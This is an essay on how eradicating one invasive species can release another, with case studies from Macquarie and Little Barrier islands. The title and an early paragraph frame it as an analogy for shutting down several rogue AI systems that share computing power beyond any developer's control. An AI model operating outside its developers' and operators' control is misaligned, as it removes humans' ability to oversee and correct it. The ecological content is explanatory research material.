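# When removing one invasive species lets another surge, and what this implies for acting against several rogue AI systems

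## What it means for one invader to release another

An invasive species is an organism that people have carried, on purpose or by accident, outside its native range, where it spreads and does harm. About 37,000 alien species have established themselves worldwide, and roughly 3,500 of them do substantial damage, according to *The IPBES invasion-management framework supports informed decision-making for managing biological invasions* (Egawa, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026). Islands hold nearly half of the world's endangered biodiversity, and removal works best there. *Eradicating multiple invasive species on inhabited islands* counts 1,224 successful eradications of invasive plants and animals on 808 islands.

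Most islands have several invasive species. These species eat one another, compete for the same food, or keep one another's predators fed, so killing off one can change the numbers of the others, sometimes increasing them. Similarly, if several AI systems were using the same computers beyond the control of any developer or operator, shutting one down might leave more computing power for the rest. This is only an analogy, and its usefulness depends on what happens in the ecological cases and why.

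### Invaders, eradication, control and release

Researchers disagree about what makes a species "invasive". The *Glossary* of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses evidence on biodiversity, reserves the term for established alien species with negative impacts. In *The impacts of biological invasions*, Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025) define it by the capacity to spread, because many species' impacts have not been assessed and because habitat change, pollution and climate change can cause the same damage. The dispute matters little for removal, since managers seldom pay to kill a harmless species, so "invader" can mean a species that both spreads and does harm.

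Eradication means removing every individual of a population from a defined area, so a team can eradicate cats from an island while the nearest mainland remains full of them. Control means holding a population down by repeated killing or removal without eliminating it. Eradication tends to be short and intensive, as Egawa and colleagues describe it, and fairly cheap while the population is small, although proving that the last animal has gone can add a good deal to the cost. Control has to continue for as long as anyone wants the benefit.

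*Eradication of Australias vertebrate pests* (2020) repeats Caughley's 1977 warning that most attempts to eliminate populations had ended as unplanned "sustained yield harvesting", in which hunters kill some of the animals each year and the survivors breed enough to replace them. Citing reviews up to 1989, it also reports that no eradication campaign against a well-established introduced vertebrate had succeeded on any continent, which helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from islands.

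Release is an increase in one population caused by the loss or decline of another that held it down. The cause is harder to demonstrate than it looks, since rats that multiply after cats are removed may be responding to a good seeding year. Rabbits surged on Macquarie Island after managers eradicated cats, and researchers still dispute how much the eradication contributed.

The remaining invader can also do more harm without being released. On Ascension Island in the South Atlantic, rat numbers did not change after cats were eradicated, but the rats took more tern chicks, as Russell recounts in *Indirect Effects of Introduced Predators on Seabird Islands*. The tern population still grew because more adults survived.

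### A small food web

A food web is a diagram of who eats whom. One example is an island with seabirds and grass where people introduced cats, rats and rabbits. The cats eat rats, rabbits and birds. The rats eat eggs and chicks. The rabbits eat the grass, where some of the birds hide their nests.

Removing the cats helps the birds directly, because cats no longer kill them. But the cats were also killing rats and rabbits, so both become more numerous. Fewer eggs hatch when there are more rats, and the extra rabbits eat the grass that hides the nests. Removal therefore ends two effects that protected the birds along with the one that harmed them.

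Each link in such a diagram has a minus sign if more of the first species means less of the second, and a plus sign if it means more. Multiplying the signs along a path gives its overall effect. Cat to bird is a minus. Cat to rat to bird is two minuses, which make a plus. Cat to rabbit to grass to bird is minus, minus, plus, which also makes a plus. Removing the cats reverses the effect of each path, so the birds gain through the first and lose through the other two. Whether they benefit overall depends on how strong each path is, which the diagram doesn't show.

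### Five ways a removal can backfire

Managers worry most about the loss of a predator. If the predator they remove was eating a second invader, the second invader can increase. Ecologists call this mesopredator release when the second invader is a smaller predator, such as the rat. If it is a grazer, such as the rabbit, the effect may extend to the plants it eats, in which case it is a trophic cascade.

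Two invaders can also eat the same food, with the stronger keeping the weaker scarce. Removing the stronger leaves the food to the weaker, an outcome known as competitor release. Rats and house mice are the usual example.

Goats and sheep eat introduced weeds as well as native shrubs. Removing the animals lets both kinds of plant grow more freely, and the weeds may spread faster than the native plants recover.

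A fourth possibility is that the invader was a predator's main prey. When the invader becomes scarce, the predator turns to other animals, which may include a native bird. This is called prey switching. Strictly speaking, it is not a release, because the bird can suffer even if the predator's numbers do not rise.

The last route occurs within a single species. In some animals, adults eat the young or outcompete them for food, so killing adults lets more young survive. If enough survive, the population, or one age class of it, can grow larger than it was before the killing, which ecologists call overcompensation. This can happen when a population is only being controlled or when an eradication is incomplete, but not after complete removal, which leaves no young to benefit.

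None of these outcomes is automatic. Russell observes that the island conservation literature has repeatedly stressed mesopredator release but documented few examples of it. Castle, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in a large field experiment and reported the result in their title, *Terrestrial mesopredators did not increase after top-predator removal*. They blame much of the confusion in earlier work on study designs too weak to establish causation.

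Prey switching is just as uncertain. Russell reports that when introduced rodents disappeared from Stewart Island in New Zealand, the cats that ate them declined instead of turning to forest birds. When a plentiful invader sustains more predators than native prey alone could support, removing the invader eventually protects the native species.

The Farallon Islands off California show how such support works. Burrowing owls arrive there each autumn, when introduced mice are abundant. Most feed for a few days and leave, but a few stay the winter and in spring start eating the ashy storm petrel, a small seabird with half its world population on the islands. The petrels on Southeast Farallon declined by 34% between 1972 and 1992. The mice do little direct harm to the petrels, but without mice, owls would have little to keep them on the island until spring. So in the same three-way arrangement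 of predator, invader and native prey, removing the invader can help or harm the native prey, depending on whether the hungry predator leaves and starves or stays and switches to that prey.

### Why surprises become likelier as invasions mature

In *Viewing invasive species removal in a whole-ecosystem context*, Zavaleta, Hobbs and Mooney (2001) made the argument that brought this problem to the attention of many conservation managers. They acknowledge that eradications often have striking benefits for native species, but they are concerned about removing one species in isolation, and they identify two conditions that make unexpected side effects more likely.

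The chance that removing one invader will release another depends partly on how many invaders interact. Two invaders make one pair that might interact, five make ten pairs, and ten make forty-five. Many of these pairs will not interact, but the opportunities for a removal to disturb something still grow much faster than the number of species.

The other condition is that the invasion is at a late stage, when invaders have eliminated native species and taken over their functional roles. These roles are what a species does in the ecosystem, such as grazing, spreading seeds or serving as food for a predator. Removing an invader early gives the native species its place back, but later there may be no native species left to return, and another invader may fill the gap.

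Introduced rabbits play a useful role on Canna Island, in the Hebrides off Scotland. They make up about 54% of the diet of the island's two breeding pairs of white-tailed sea eagles, a species conservationists have brought back to Scotland. The island's feral cats lived largely on rats and rabbits until managers eradicated the rats. Russell suggests that the cats could then eat more rabbits, leaving too few for the eagles, or turn to the island's wood mice and seabirds. These are predictions, not observations, but they show how a sound decision to eradicate rats could harm eagles.

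It is unclear how far invaders take over native roles. Russell finds that introduced animals generally fail to replace native pollinators and seed dispersers, or replace them poorly. This suggests that the second condition applies better to feeding relationships, where an eagle can eat almost any rabbit-sized animal, than to relationships that evolved over a long time between a particular bird and a particular flower.

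Zavaleta and colleagues recommend mapping the food web and listing functional roles before a removal, and treating eradication as one step in a longer process of assessment and restoration. Their argument addresses when to expect removals to cause problems, but does not establish how often they do, which requires counting cases.

### Why managers still remove one species at a time

If removing one species carries this risk, the obvious answer is to remove all the invaders together, but managers have mostly not done so. Most of the successes counted in *Eradicating multiple invasive species on inhabited islands* involved a single vertebrate species on an uninhabited island.

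Limited money and technique can both prevent managers from removing every invader at once. An eradication needs most of its funds at the start, and a half-funded one may achieve nothing lasting. A method that finds every cat may do nothing about mice, and for some invaders no workable method exists at the scale required. Christmas Island, an Australian territory of 135 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean, has both difficulties. A programme to eradicate cats began there in 2010, with plans for rats to follow. Plein, O'Brien and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control*, judge complete rat control unrealistic there because eradicating rats on tropical islands is expensive and difficult, though other researchers had recommended controlling rats at the same time as cats.

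A bird that is losing most of its chicks to cats may die out before a five-year study of rats is finished. Russell accepts that managers facing an imminent extinction have to act on partial knowledge, and recommends a judicious mix of research and action.

Sometimes managers do not know that the second invader is there. Scientists studied Surprise Island, a 24-hectare atoll near New Caledonia, from 2002 to 2005 to prepare for eradicating its black rats, and found previously unrecorded house mice living in the middle of the island. Killing the rats alone might well have let the mouse population explode, so the team changed the plan and eradicated both species. Few projects can have several kinds of specialist study such a small island for three years.

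New Zealand's government aims to eradicate stoats, ship rats and possums from the whole country by 2050, but even programmes this ambitious have to choose which species to target first. *Niche partitioning in a guild of invasive mammalian predators* supports starting with stoats where managers cannot deal with all the invasive predators at once, though it warns that this could release the animals stoats eat.

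### Surprises in kind and surprises in size

Ecologists expect some release of prey once the stoats are gone, but they do not know how large it will be. If it is far larger than anyone planned for, it will be a surprise in size, meaning that people foresaw the effect but underestimated it. A surprise in kind is an effect that nobody foresaw. If the team on Surprise Island had never found the mice, an eruption of mice there would have been a surprise in kind.

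After a bad result, an effect that someone foresaw is easy to mistake for one that nobody could have predicted. The test is whether a management plan or published paper described the effect beforehand. If one did, the mistake was in estimating the effect, or in deciding to go ahead without an estimate.

They also call for different precautions. Surveys and food-web diagrams guard against surprises in kind, and *Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?* says food-web theory can give advance notice of unexpected consequences. A diagram is little help against surprises in size, because it shows the direction of each effect but not its strength. Many mathematical models don't solve this problem either. Russell points out that they tend to describe equilibrium, the state in which populations have settled down, while the danger may come in the unsettled period right after a removal. A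 released herbivore can boom and then crash, the pattern studied in *Modeling herbivore functional responses causing boom-bust dynamics following predator removal*. Even a short period at low numbers is dangerous for a species that is already rare, because it loses genetic diversity and a single bushfire could wipe it out.

Plein and colleagues found a way to work on size without predicting it. They did not try to forecast how many rats would appear on Christmas Island once the cats had gone. They asked how many extra rats it would take to cancel the benefit to the red-tailed tropicbird, a seabird that nests on the ground. In their model cats eat adult birds and nestlings, while rats eat eggs and nestlings. The energy each predator needs per day, together with the make-up of its diet, gives the number of birds or eggs it takes. The model then divides the number of young from one season that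 survive to breeding age by the number of adults lost in that season. If the ratio is below one, the population shrinks. Setting it to exactly one gives a straight line:

maximum tolerable rats = critical number of rats − (cat equivalence × number of cats)

The central estimate is that the birds could withstand up to 1,607 rats if there were no cats, or 21 cats if there were no rats. The cat equivalence, meaning the number of rats that do as much damage as one cat, is therefore 77. Removing a cat helps the birds as long as fewer than 77 additional rats take its place.

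The 95% interval for that last figure is wide, from 30 to 174. The model uses cat diet data from the Galápagos and rat diet data from Stewart Island, and the share of eggs in the rats' diet is an assumption. Suppose managers removed 20 cats and the rats then increased by 1,000, or 50 for each cat removed. The tropicbirds would still be better off on the central estimate, but at the low end of the interval they would be worse off than before the removal.

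## Macquarie Island: rabbits after the removal of cats

Managers eradicated cats from Macquarie Island to save seabirds, but rabbits then multiplied and mostly harmed plants. On Christmas Island, the benefit and harm of removing cats could both be measured in a single seabird species, but that isn't possible here. Ecologists have argued about the case since 2009, because a rabbit disease that managers had relied on for twenty years was failing at about the time the last cats died.

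Macquarie Island is a strip of tussock grass, herbs and bog in the Southern Ocean, about halfway between Australia and Antarctica. It is 34 km long and up to 5 km wide, with an area of about 128 square kilometres. It belongs to the Australian state of Tasmania, whose Parks and Wildlife Service manages it.

### How cats and rabbits came to share the island

Sealers found the island in 1810 and had brought cats there by 1815, according to *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016). Rats and mice came ashore by accident, and sealers added rabbits for food in the late 1870s. Two birds that lived nowhere else, a rail and a parakeet, died out.

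The cats ate rabbits and petrels, which are seabirds that nest in burrows. They killed about 60,000 burrowing seabirds a year, according to an assessment in the early 1970s. The island's large plants, including its tall tussock grass and the Macquarie Island cabbage, had evolved without grazing animals, and the rabbits ate them. In 1960 the botanists Costin and Moore predicted that the grassland was "doomed to destruction".

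*Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact* (Terauds, Doube and colleagues, 2014) describes the attempts to control the rabbits. Poisoned oats achieved little in the early 1960s. In 1966 managers tried the Myxoma virus, which causes the deadly rabbit disease myxomatosis, but it did not take hold, presumably because nothing on the island carried it from one rabbit to the next. Staff therefore introduced the European rabbit flea in 1968, spent ten years distributing it, and in December 1978 brought in a different strain of the virus, which worked. Terauds and colleagues estimate that the island had about 355,000 rabbits in June 1977 and, less than ten years later, only 20,000 to 30,000.

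The disease did not sustain itself well on Macquarie, so staff had to reintroduce it almost every year by shooting live rabbits with air-gun pellets soaked in the virus. With few rabbits left, the plants grew back over the next two decades.

Managers had been killing cats since the mid-1970s, and in 1998 they began a dedicated eradication. They used cage traps and guns first, then leg-hold traps for the remaining cats. The totals were 761 cats caught from 1996 onwards and 216,574 trap nights (one trap set for one night), according to *How the feral cats of Australia's sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island were successfully eradicated*, from ACAP, the international agreement that protects albatrosses and petrels. The last cat died in 2000.

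### The rabbit increase and how researchers measured it

Rabbit numbers began to rise slowly in the mid-to-late 1990s, then rose fast after 2000, reaching about 221,600 in 2005. Bradshaw (2004), who had last visited in 2002, concluded from the state of the plants at Cabbage Cove that rabbits had increased a good deal since then, and suggested that the loss of the cats might help explain the increase.

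In 2009 a team from the Australian Antarctic Division, two universities and a private company made that explanation famous with *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues). They combined rabbit counts, vegetation plot surveys and satellite images, and described a trophic cascade from the cats through the rabbits to the vegetation. Nearly 40% of the island's area had changed, almost 20% of it moderately to severely, according to Innovations Report's *While the cat's away*.

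Rabbits were counted in fixed two-hectare plots. Once a month, an observer on higher ground searched each plot with binoculars for about fifteen minutes, and researchers scaled the totals up to the whole island. There were eight plots from 1974. Staff added seven more in 2005, mostly near the coast, because rabbits seemed to be increasing faster there than on the plateau, where many of the old plots lay.

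Observers miss rabbits that are in burrows or behind tussocks. Terauds and colleagues later compared binocular and thermal-camera counts of the same plots, and the thermal-camera counts were more than twice as high. Their corrected totals, given above, are therefore much higher than those available in 2009. Both sets of totals show a similar trend, but any figure from the 2009 argument for "extra rabbits" is based on the older, lower totals.

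To find the cause of the increase, Bergstrom and colleagues used regression models to estimate how much rabbit numbers differed between years with and without cats. The models controlled for the weather and the virus, but recorded the virus only as present or absent. The team concluded that the return of the rabbits "can be clearly ascribed to the removal of cats". They also calculated from the cats' diet that the cat population could have eaten between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, which was most or all of the rabbits on the island by the counts of the time.

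### The objections

Later that year, Dowding, Murphy and three colleagues published a rebuttal, *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*. One of the five, Keith Springer, was from the Parks and Wildlife Service, the agency that had eradicated the cats. They accepted that rabbits did great damage after 2000, but argued that no one had shown the loss of the cats to be the sole cause. They proposed that it was one of four causes.

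Their main alternative explanation is the virus. No new stock was available from early 1999 until late 2000. The manufacturer made a final batch in October 2000, with an expiry date of April 2002, and staff used it over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. The virus may also have become less effective, since blood samples from live rabbits in 2004 showed that many had survived exposure to it, at least until then. A model that treats the virus as fully present in all those years cannot show the effect of these changes.

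Food and weather are the other two possible causes of the surge. After twenty years of low rabbit numbers, plants that rabbits like to eat covered the island. Autumns were also warmer than average in four of the six years after 2001, which may have helped young rabbits survive.

Dowding and colleagues also doubt that cats ever held the rabbits down. Cats had been on Macquarie for about sixty years when rabbits arrived in 1878, yet the rabbits established themselves. Rabbit numbers peaked around 1950, in the mid-1960s and again in 1977–78, while cats were still on the island. When the 2009 models used all the data from 1974 onward, including a few years before the virus, the best predictors of rabbit numbers were the virus and rainfall. Cats became a significant predictor only when the virus was left out.

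They argue that the diet calculation leaves out breeding. A study in the 1974–75 season found an average of 19.3 young per breeding female. At that rate, 2,000 females would produce almost 40,000 young in a year, far more than the cats could eat.

This last objection, about the breeding rate, shows that the diet calculation proves little, but it does not show that cats were unimportant. In a steady population deaths match births, so nearly all of those 40,000 young rabbits would have to die of something. On these figures, cats could have accounted for between a tenth and a third of the deaths. Whether that held the population down depends on how many of the rabbits they ate would otherwise have starved or died of disease, and neither side had data on that.

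### The reply

In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom and colleagues replied that seabirds were far more plentiful when rabbits arrived, and were still a large part of the cats' diet in the early 1970s. Cats with plenty of birds to eat might well have left rabbits alone. By 1997 the petrels had largely gone and rabbits were the cats' main food, so cats could have kept rabbit numbers down in the 1990s even if they had not done so before.

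The team also rebuilt the model, replacing the yes-or-no variable for 1991 to 2006 with the number of rabbits that staff hit with virus pellets each year, which the Parks and Wildlife Service had given them. Hits fell in 2000 but afterwards were generally within or above the earlier range. To allow for the expiry date, the team set the figure for 2003 to 2006 at one hit a year, which amounts to assuming that the virus had almost no further effect.

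The absence of cats remained significant. With the lower of two sets of rabbit estimates, its coefficient is 0.165. Because the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of rabbit numbers, this means multiplying them by 10 to the power 0.165, or about 1.46, which is a 46% increase. The higher set gives a coefficient of 0.248, or an increase of about 77%. Bergstrom and colleagues translate these results into roughly 20,000 and 40,000 extra rabbits.

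The reply describes the virus's effect as small because its coefficient was only −0.00034 in the first version and was not significant in the second. But −0.00034 is the effect of one hit, and the scale on the reply's chart of yearly hits runs up to 1,600. In a year with about 485 hits, the effect would be −0.165, as large as the effect of having no cats. By the reply's own numbers, the virus could therefore have mattered as much as the cats did.

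A rise of 46% or 77% is also far smaller than the fivefold increase that Terauds and colleagues later found between 2001 and 2006. The comparison is rough, because the model estimates an average over all the years without cats, while a rabbit population takes several years to build up. Still, the regrown vegetation, which the model did not include, could explain much of the difference.

### Why the two causes are hard to separate

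To separate the effects of cats and the virus, researchers would need years with both, years with neither, and years with each alone. Macquarie's history is very unevenly divided among these four conditions.

| Years | Cats | Myxoma virus | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1978 | Present, with some control | None until December 1978 | Peak of about 355,000 |
| 1979–1998 | Present, with some control | Fresh virus almost every year | Fall to 20,000–30,000, then a slow rise from the mid-1990s |
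| 1999–2000 | Last ones killed | No new stock until late 2000 | Rising |
| 2001–2002 | None | Final batch, in date until April 2002 | Rising fast |
| 2003–2006 | None | Final batch, out of date | Peak of about 221,600 in 2005 |

The most informative period would be one with no cats and a fully working virus. Only 2001 and the first months of 2002 come close, and even then supplies of the virus were limited. The reply's model depends almost entirely on that short period to separate the effect of cats from that of the virus. Rabbits were increasing then, which supports a cat effect. But they also had twenty years' growth of food, and their numbers had begun to rise before the last cat died. That early rise doesn't rule out a cat effect, because managers had stepped up the killing of cats from 1996.

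The two causes may also have worked together. A rabbit with myxomatosis goes blind but keeps moving about, so cats can catch it easily, and some of the rabbits they caught might otherwise have recovered. Research in semi-arid Australia found that predators can keep rabbit numbers low when rabbits are scarce, but not once they become numerous. On Macquarie, the virus might have reduced rabbits to numbers that cats could control. Dowding and colleagues raise this possibility but say there is no evidence for or against it.

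If this is what happened, no single share of the increase can be attributed to removing the cats. Suppose, for illustration, that the island would have 300,000 rabbits with neither control, 250,000 with cats alone, 100,000 with the virus alone and 25,000 with both. Removing the cats adds 75,000 rabbits if the virus is working and 50,000 if it has already failed. Managers could have learned which case applied by keeping the virus at full strength for several years after the last cat was gone, or by stopping it on only part of the island, but the end of virus production ruled out the first option.

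Bergstrom and colleagues established that rabbits transformed much of the island within a few years, and made a reasonable case that losing the cats contributed. They did not establish that it was the main cause. Dowding and colleagues showed that the original model could not support such a firm conclusion, and that rabbits had been more numerous in the 1970s, when cats lived all over the island. But they still included the cats' removal in their own list of causes.

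Later writers have mostly concluded that the increase in rabbits had several causes. *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output*, a study of the island's albatrosses, lists all four without ranking them. Terauds and colleagues, including Springer, describe both positions but do not choose between them. They add that the fall in rabbit numbers after 2005 had no apparent connection with anything managers did. The rabbits had probably eaten most of their food.

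Cats also ate rats and mice, so removing the cats might have caused a mesopredator release as well. Bergstrom and colleagues calculated from the cats' diet that 103,000 mice and 36,600 rats had entered the ecosystem since the eradication. Dowding and colleagues object that this again ignores breeding, and that nobody had shown that cats were limiting the rodents. On Macquarie, the evidence for a release of rodents is far weaker than the evidence for a release of rabbits.

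### What managers had foreseen

The main surprise was the size of the rabbit increase. The 1996 plan for removing the cats acknowledged that rabbits might increase, budgeted for more virus, and made rabbit control part of the programme. Dowding and colleagues cite this plan to dispute the claim that the consequences were unintended. They say that when the cat eradication began, nobody knew the virus would become unobtainable.

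Bergstrom and colleagues agree that the plan mentioned the risk, but found only one sentence about it. The plan focused mainly on the risk of prey switching, in which hungry cats might turn to the remaining seabirds if managers kept killing rabbits but left the cats alone. Other documents of the period assumed that the vegetation would keep recovering.

The plan's weak point was that it depended on one product, the virus, from one supplier. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that if managers had expected removing cats to have a large effect, they would have put much more effort into other methods as soon as they learned that production of the virus was ending. The last batch came out in October 2000, and full funding for the next programme arrived in 2007. Someone who thinks removing cats had little to do with the increase can still accept this criticism, because the failure of the virus was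 reason enough to expect more rabbits.

### What the birds gained

Dowding and colleagues took the 2009 paper to mean that removing only the cats had been a mistake. Bergstrom and colleagues deny that they meant this, and call the cat eradication much needed. The seabird figures support their view that it was needed.

In the 1970s cats ate an estimated 11,000 white-headed petrels a year, and only 15% of nests produced a chick that survived to fly. The species was probably close to disappearing from the island. *Ridding Macquarie Island of pests pays off as seabirds come back* (2024) reports about 12,800 breeding pairs today, with around 80% of nests succeeding. Grey petrels had vanished from the island and blue petrels survived only on offshore rock stacks, but both now breed on the main island again. Researchers confirmed the first grey petrel nests in May 2000, after an absence of more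 than eighty years.

Since the cat eradication, blue petrels have increased by 14% a year and grey petrels by 10%, according to a study summarised by ACAP. The cat eradication accounts for only part of these gains. Rats, which remained until 2011, also kept blue petrels off the main island. Birds arriving from elsewhere contributed to the growth, and both species started from very low numbers. White-headed petrels, which never left, are increasing by only about 1% a year.

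How to weigh these birds against the damaged slopes depends partly on what can recover. Small fenced plots had shown that Macquarie's plants return quickly when grazing stops, whereas the lost rail and parakeet are extinct. This is a strong argument for having dealt with the cats first, even if it meant some years of heavy grazing. The argument is incomplete, though, because heavy grazing also affected the landforms, and by 2009 Tasmania had listed four of the island's plant species as endangered.

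Removing all the invasive mammals at once was not realistic in the 1990s. Springer reports that even in 2004, when planning for the rats and mice began, the largest islands from which anyone had tried to remove black rats and house mice measured 1,000 and 800 hectares respectively. Macquarie covers 12,785 hectares. Researchers have since used network models of the island's food web to explore whether removing the species in a different order would have worked better.

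### The A$24 million

The 2009 paper warned that further conservation work on Macquarie would cost more than A$24 million. Many readers attributed this cost to the removal of the cats, but Dowding and colleagues disagree. A 1991 management plan had already committed the island's managers to eradicating rabbits, rats and mice, or controlling them long term, once suitable methods existed. Most of the cost was for buying, shipping and spreading bait, an expense that would have been much the same whether or not the cats were still there and however many rabbits there were.

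The figure is therefore the cost of finishing a job that managers already intended to do. The work eventually cost about A$20 million, against a budget of A$24.7 million. The rabbit increase also caused several years of damage and perhaps left managers less choice about when to act. That loss was smaller and less definite, and nobody has put a price on it.

### Removing rabbits, rats and mice together

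Rabbits, rats and mice will all eat the same poisoned cereal pellets, so one operation could target all three. The poison was brodifacoum, which stops blood from clotting. Helicopters would spread the pellets over the whole island in winter, when the animals were hungry and most seabirds were away. Planners expected the bait to kill slightly more than 99% of the rabbits, so hunters with dogs would then look for the survivors.

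The team gave up on its first attempt, in 2010, after baiting about a tenth of the island. Its ship had left Hobart about a month late, and low cloud and wind had grounded the helicopters for weeks. Over the following months, searchers found 960 dead birds, mostly gulls, giant petrels and skuas, which are large scavenging and predatory seabirds. Many had fed on poisoned rabbits. The government ordered a review, which concluded that abandoning the project would do more harm than continuing.

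Before trying again, the team reduced the number of rabbits, because poisoned rabbits could in turn poison the birds that ate them. In February 2011 staff spread carrots laced with rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, which infects only rabbits, at ten places. Within about three months the virus had killed 80% to 90% of the rabbits. Springer and Carmichael (2012), in *Non-Target Species Management for the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project*, explain that the virus had to be released early enough for scavengers and decay to clear the carcasses before the bait fell, but not so early that plants would regrow and the surviving rabbits might ignore the bait.

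Helicopters spread bait over the whole island twice between May and July 2011, and a third time over the areas with the most rabbits and rats. Searchers found 1,464 dead birds, including 603 kelp gulls, 439 giant petrels and 282 skuas. That is about 0.11 per hectare baited, compared with 0.93 in 2010. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because gulls and giant petrels travel, and the small area baited in 2010 may have drawn in birds from all over the island.

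The hunters had expected to find more than a hundred surviving rabbits but killed only 13, including a litter of four young. The last known rabbits died in November 2011. Teams with dogs kept searching until March 2014, covering more than 92,000 km on foot, and in April the Parks and Wildlife Service declared all three species eradicated.

### The island since 2011

Native plants recovered first, with tussock grass and the Macquarie Island cabbage starting to regrow within a year. In a tenth-anniversary account by the Australian Antarctic Division, a scientist who had known the island before the eradication and walked its length again described tussocks twice a person's height. Streams have recovered more slowly. According to Scientia's *Restoring the Flow*, their communities of small animals had still not returned to their 1992 state five years after the rabbits had gone, perhaps because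 of lingering sediment and missing plant cover.

Skuas were harmed by the eradication, as the eagles on Canna might be. They had eaten rabbits for over a century, and the number of skua nests fell by almost half after the eradication. The NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *How rabbit eradication has impacted the brown skua population on Macquarie Island* reports that poisoning did more immediate damage than the loss of food. Most of the skuas now hunt penguins, and pairs that nest near penguin colonies breed more successfully than those farther away. Nest numbers have since recovered to about three-quarters of their earlier level, according to IMAS's *Research reveals flow-on effect of invasive mammal eradication on remote Macquarie Island*.

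Managers had expected some drop in skua numbers because they assumed that rabbits had pushed the population above its natural size. Mary-Anne Lea, one of the researchers, doubts this. Cats and rats had destroyed the petrels that skuas once ate, so rabbits may only have replaced a lost food supply. If so, skua numbers could eventually rise again as the petrels recover.

One unforeseen effect was harmless. Before 2014, botanists knew the native grass *Poa litorosa* from only four small populations on the island. *Change in the distribution of the indigenous grass Poa litorosa* documents its dramatic spread since the rabbits disappeared.

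Introduced plants grew back as well. Springer (2012), in *Ecological Restoration of Sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island*, names two that were regenerating within a year of the baiting: the common lawn grass *Poa annua* and the chickweed *Cerastium fontanum*. *Poa annua* had been one of the rabbits' main foods, so it was likely to benefit from their removal. Five years on, it still occupied ground that native plants might otherwise have taken, but neither Springer nor Scientia reports a measured increase across the island. Tall native tussocks have meanwhile grown back on many of the slopes the rabbits had stripped.

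## Little Barrier Island: rats after the removal of cats

Removing cats from Little Barrier Island, off the north of New Zealand, both helped and harmed the same seabird, which allows a comparison that Macquarie did not. Cats and rats both preyed on this bird, Cook's petrel. While both predators were still present, ornithologists began recording the share of burrows that produced a chick. That share fell after managers eradicated the cats, then rose far above its starting level after they eradicated the rats too.

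### The island and its petrels

Little Barrier, also called Hauturu, is a steep, forested old volcano of about 3,000 hectares. Pacific rats, a small species that Māori call kiore, probably came with early Māori settlers, and cats arrived around 1867 (Griffiths, Bell and colleagues, 2019, *Costs and benefits for biodiversity following rat and cat eradication*). Most of New Zealand's other invasive mammals never established themselves there.

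Cook's petrel weighs about 190 grams, lays one egg a season and can live for thirty years. More than 50,000 pairs nest on the island, most above 350 metres. Imber, West and Cooper (2003), in *Cook's petrel (Pterodroma cookii)*, report that parents take turns of about two weeks on the egg, and that a bird that has lost too much weight sometimes leaves before its mate returns, exposing the egg to rats. In 1973, parents left 26% of 31 eggs unattended in this way, and rats ate all of the unattended eggs. Once the egg hatches, a parent guards the chick for only a day or two. Cats could kill petrels of any age but mostly caught birds that had not yet bred, which sit on the forest floor at night and call.

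Managers removed the cats between 1977 and 1980, mainly with leg-hold traps and poisoned bait. They expected Cook's petrel to benefit. Rats remained on the island until the winter of 2004, when helicopters twice spread poisoned bait over all of it.

### Breeding before and after each removal

In 2007 Matt Rayner and four colleagues combined the older burrow records with their own. When both cats and rats were present, a chick survived to leave the nest in 32% of breeding burrows, according to the NZ Herald's report on their paper. The figure was 9% with rats alone and 59% with neither predator.

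Imber and colleagues had already published much of the early record season by season, from burrows about 700 metres up. Breeding success was 40% in each of the first two seasons, beginning in 1971, and between 26% and 35% in the next five they measured, ending with 1981–82. It averaged less than 13% over five seasons between 1984 and 2003. Rats took 12.5% of eggs in 1972–73 and 32% the following season. Imber and colleagues estimated that in the 2001 and 2003 seasons, rats destroyed the eggs or chicks of 70% to 90% of the pairs that could otherwise have succeeded.

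After 2004, breeding success on the high ground rose from an average of 5% to about 60% in the next season, according to Griffiths and colleagues. Wilson (2009), in *Cook's petrel remains*, puts that season at 70%. Bird rescue centres on the nearby mainland received ten times as many newly fledged chicks as before.

Griffiths and colleagues call the fall in breeding after the cat eradication unanticipated. If so, this type of effect was unforeseen, unlike the increase in rabbits on Macquarie.

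### Why altitude mattered

Rats did most of their damage on high ground. In 2003, with rats still on the island, 68% of 22 burrows at an altitude of 60 metres fledged a chick, compared with at most 9% of the burrows near the summit. Imber and colleagues found a similar difference on Whenua Hou, at the other end of New Zealand, where managers eradicated Pacific rats in 1998.

| Share of burrows fledging a chick | Rats present | Rats gone |
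|---|---|---|
| Little Barrier, low ground | 68% (2003 only) | Little changed |
| Little Barrier, high ground | About 5% | About 60% |
| Whenua Hou, low ground | 66% | 72% |
| Whenua Hou, high ground | 32% | 77% |

Live Science's *Birds Glad Cats Eat Rats* quotes the 2007 paper as calling the small effect at low altitude "puzzling". Rayner's team suggested that rats on the lower slopes have a wider range of other food and so need eggs and chicks less.

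Whenua Hou gives this some support. While rats lived there, an average of 7.3% of the high burrows succeeded in El Niño years, when the Pacific warms and weather changes over a wide area, compared with 52% in other years. The low burrows showed no such pattern. In 2002–03, the first El Niño season the team measured after the rats had gone, 88% of the high burrows succeeded. Imber and colleagues suspect that El Niño reduced the rats' supply of plant food and that the rats turned to petrels. They found no link with El Niño on Little Barrier itself.

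The food explanation, however, is somewhat hard to reconcile with mesopredator release. Cats can limit rat numbers only where the rats would otherwise have enough food to multiply. If hunger drove the rats near the summit to eat petrels, it was probably limiting their numbers too, so removing the cats should have made less difference. Russell, Lecomte and colleagues (2009), in *Intraguild predation and mesopredator release effect on long-lived prey*, point out that rats short of other food may do severe damage whether or not cats are present.

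Both may be right, at different times of year. Cats on Little Barrier ate mainly petrels in summer and mainly rats in August, when the petrels were away at sea. The cats could therefore have left fewer rats alive at the start of the petrels' breeding season, even if food limited rat numbers later in the year.

### What a record from one island can prove

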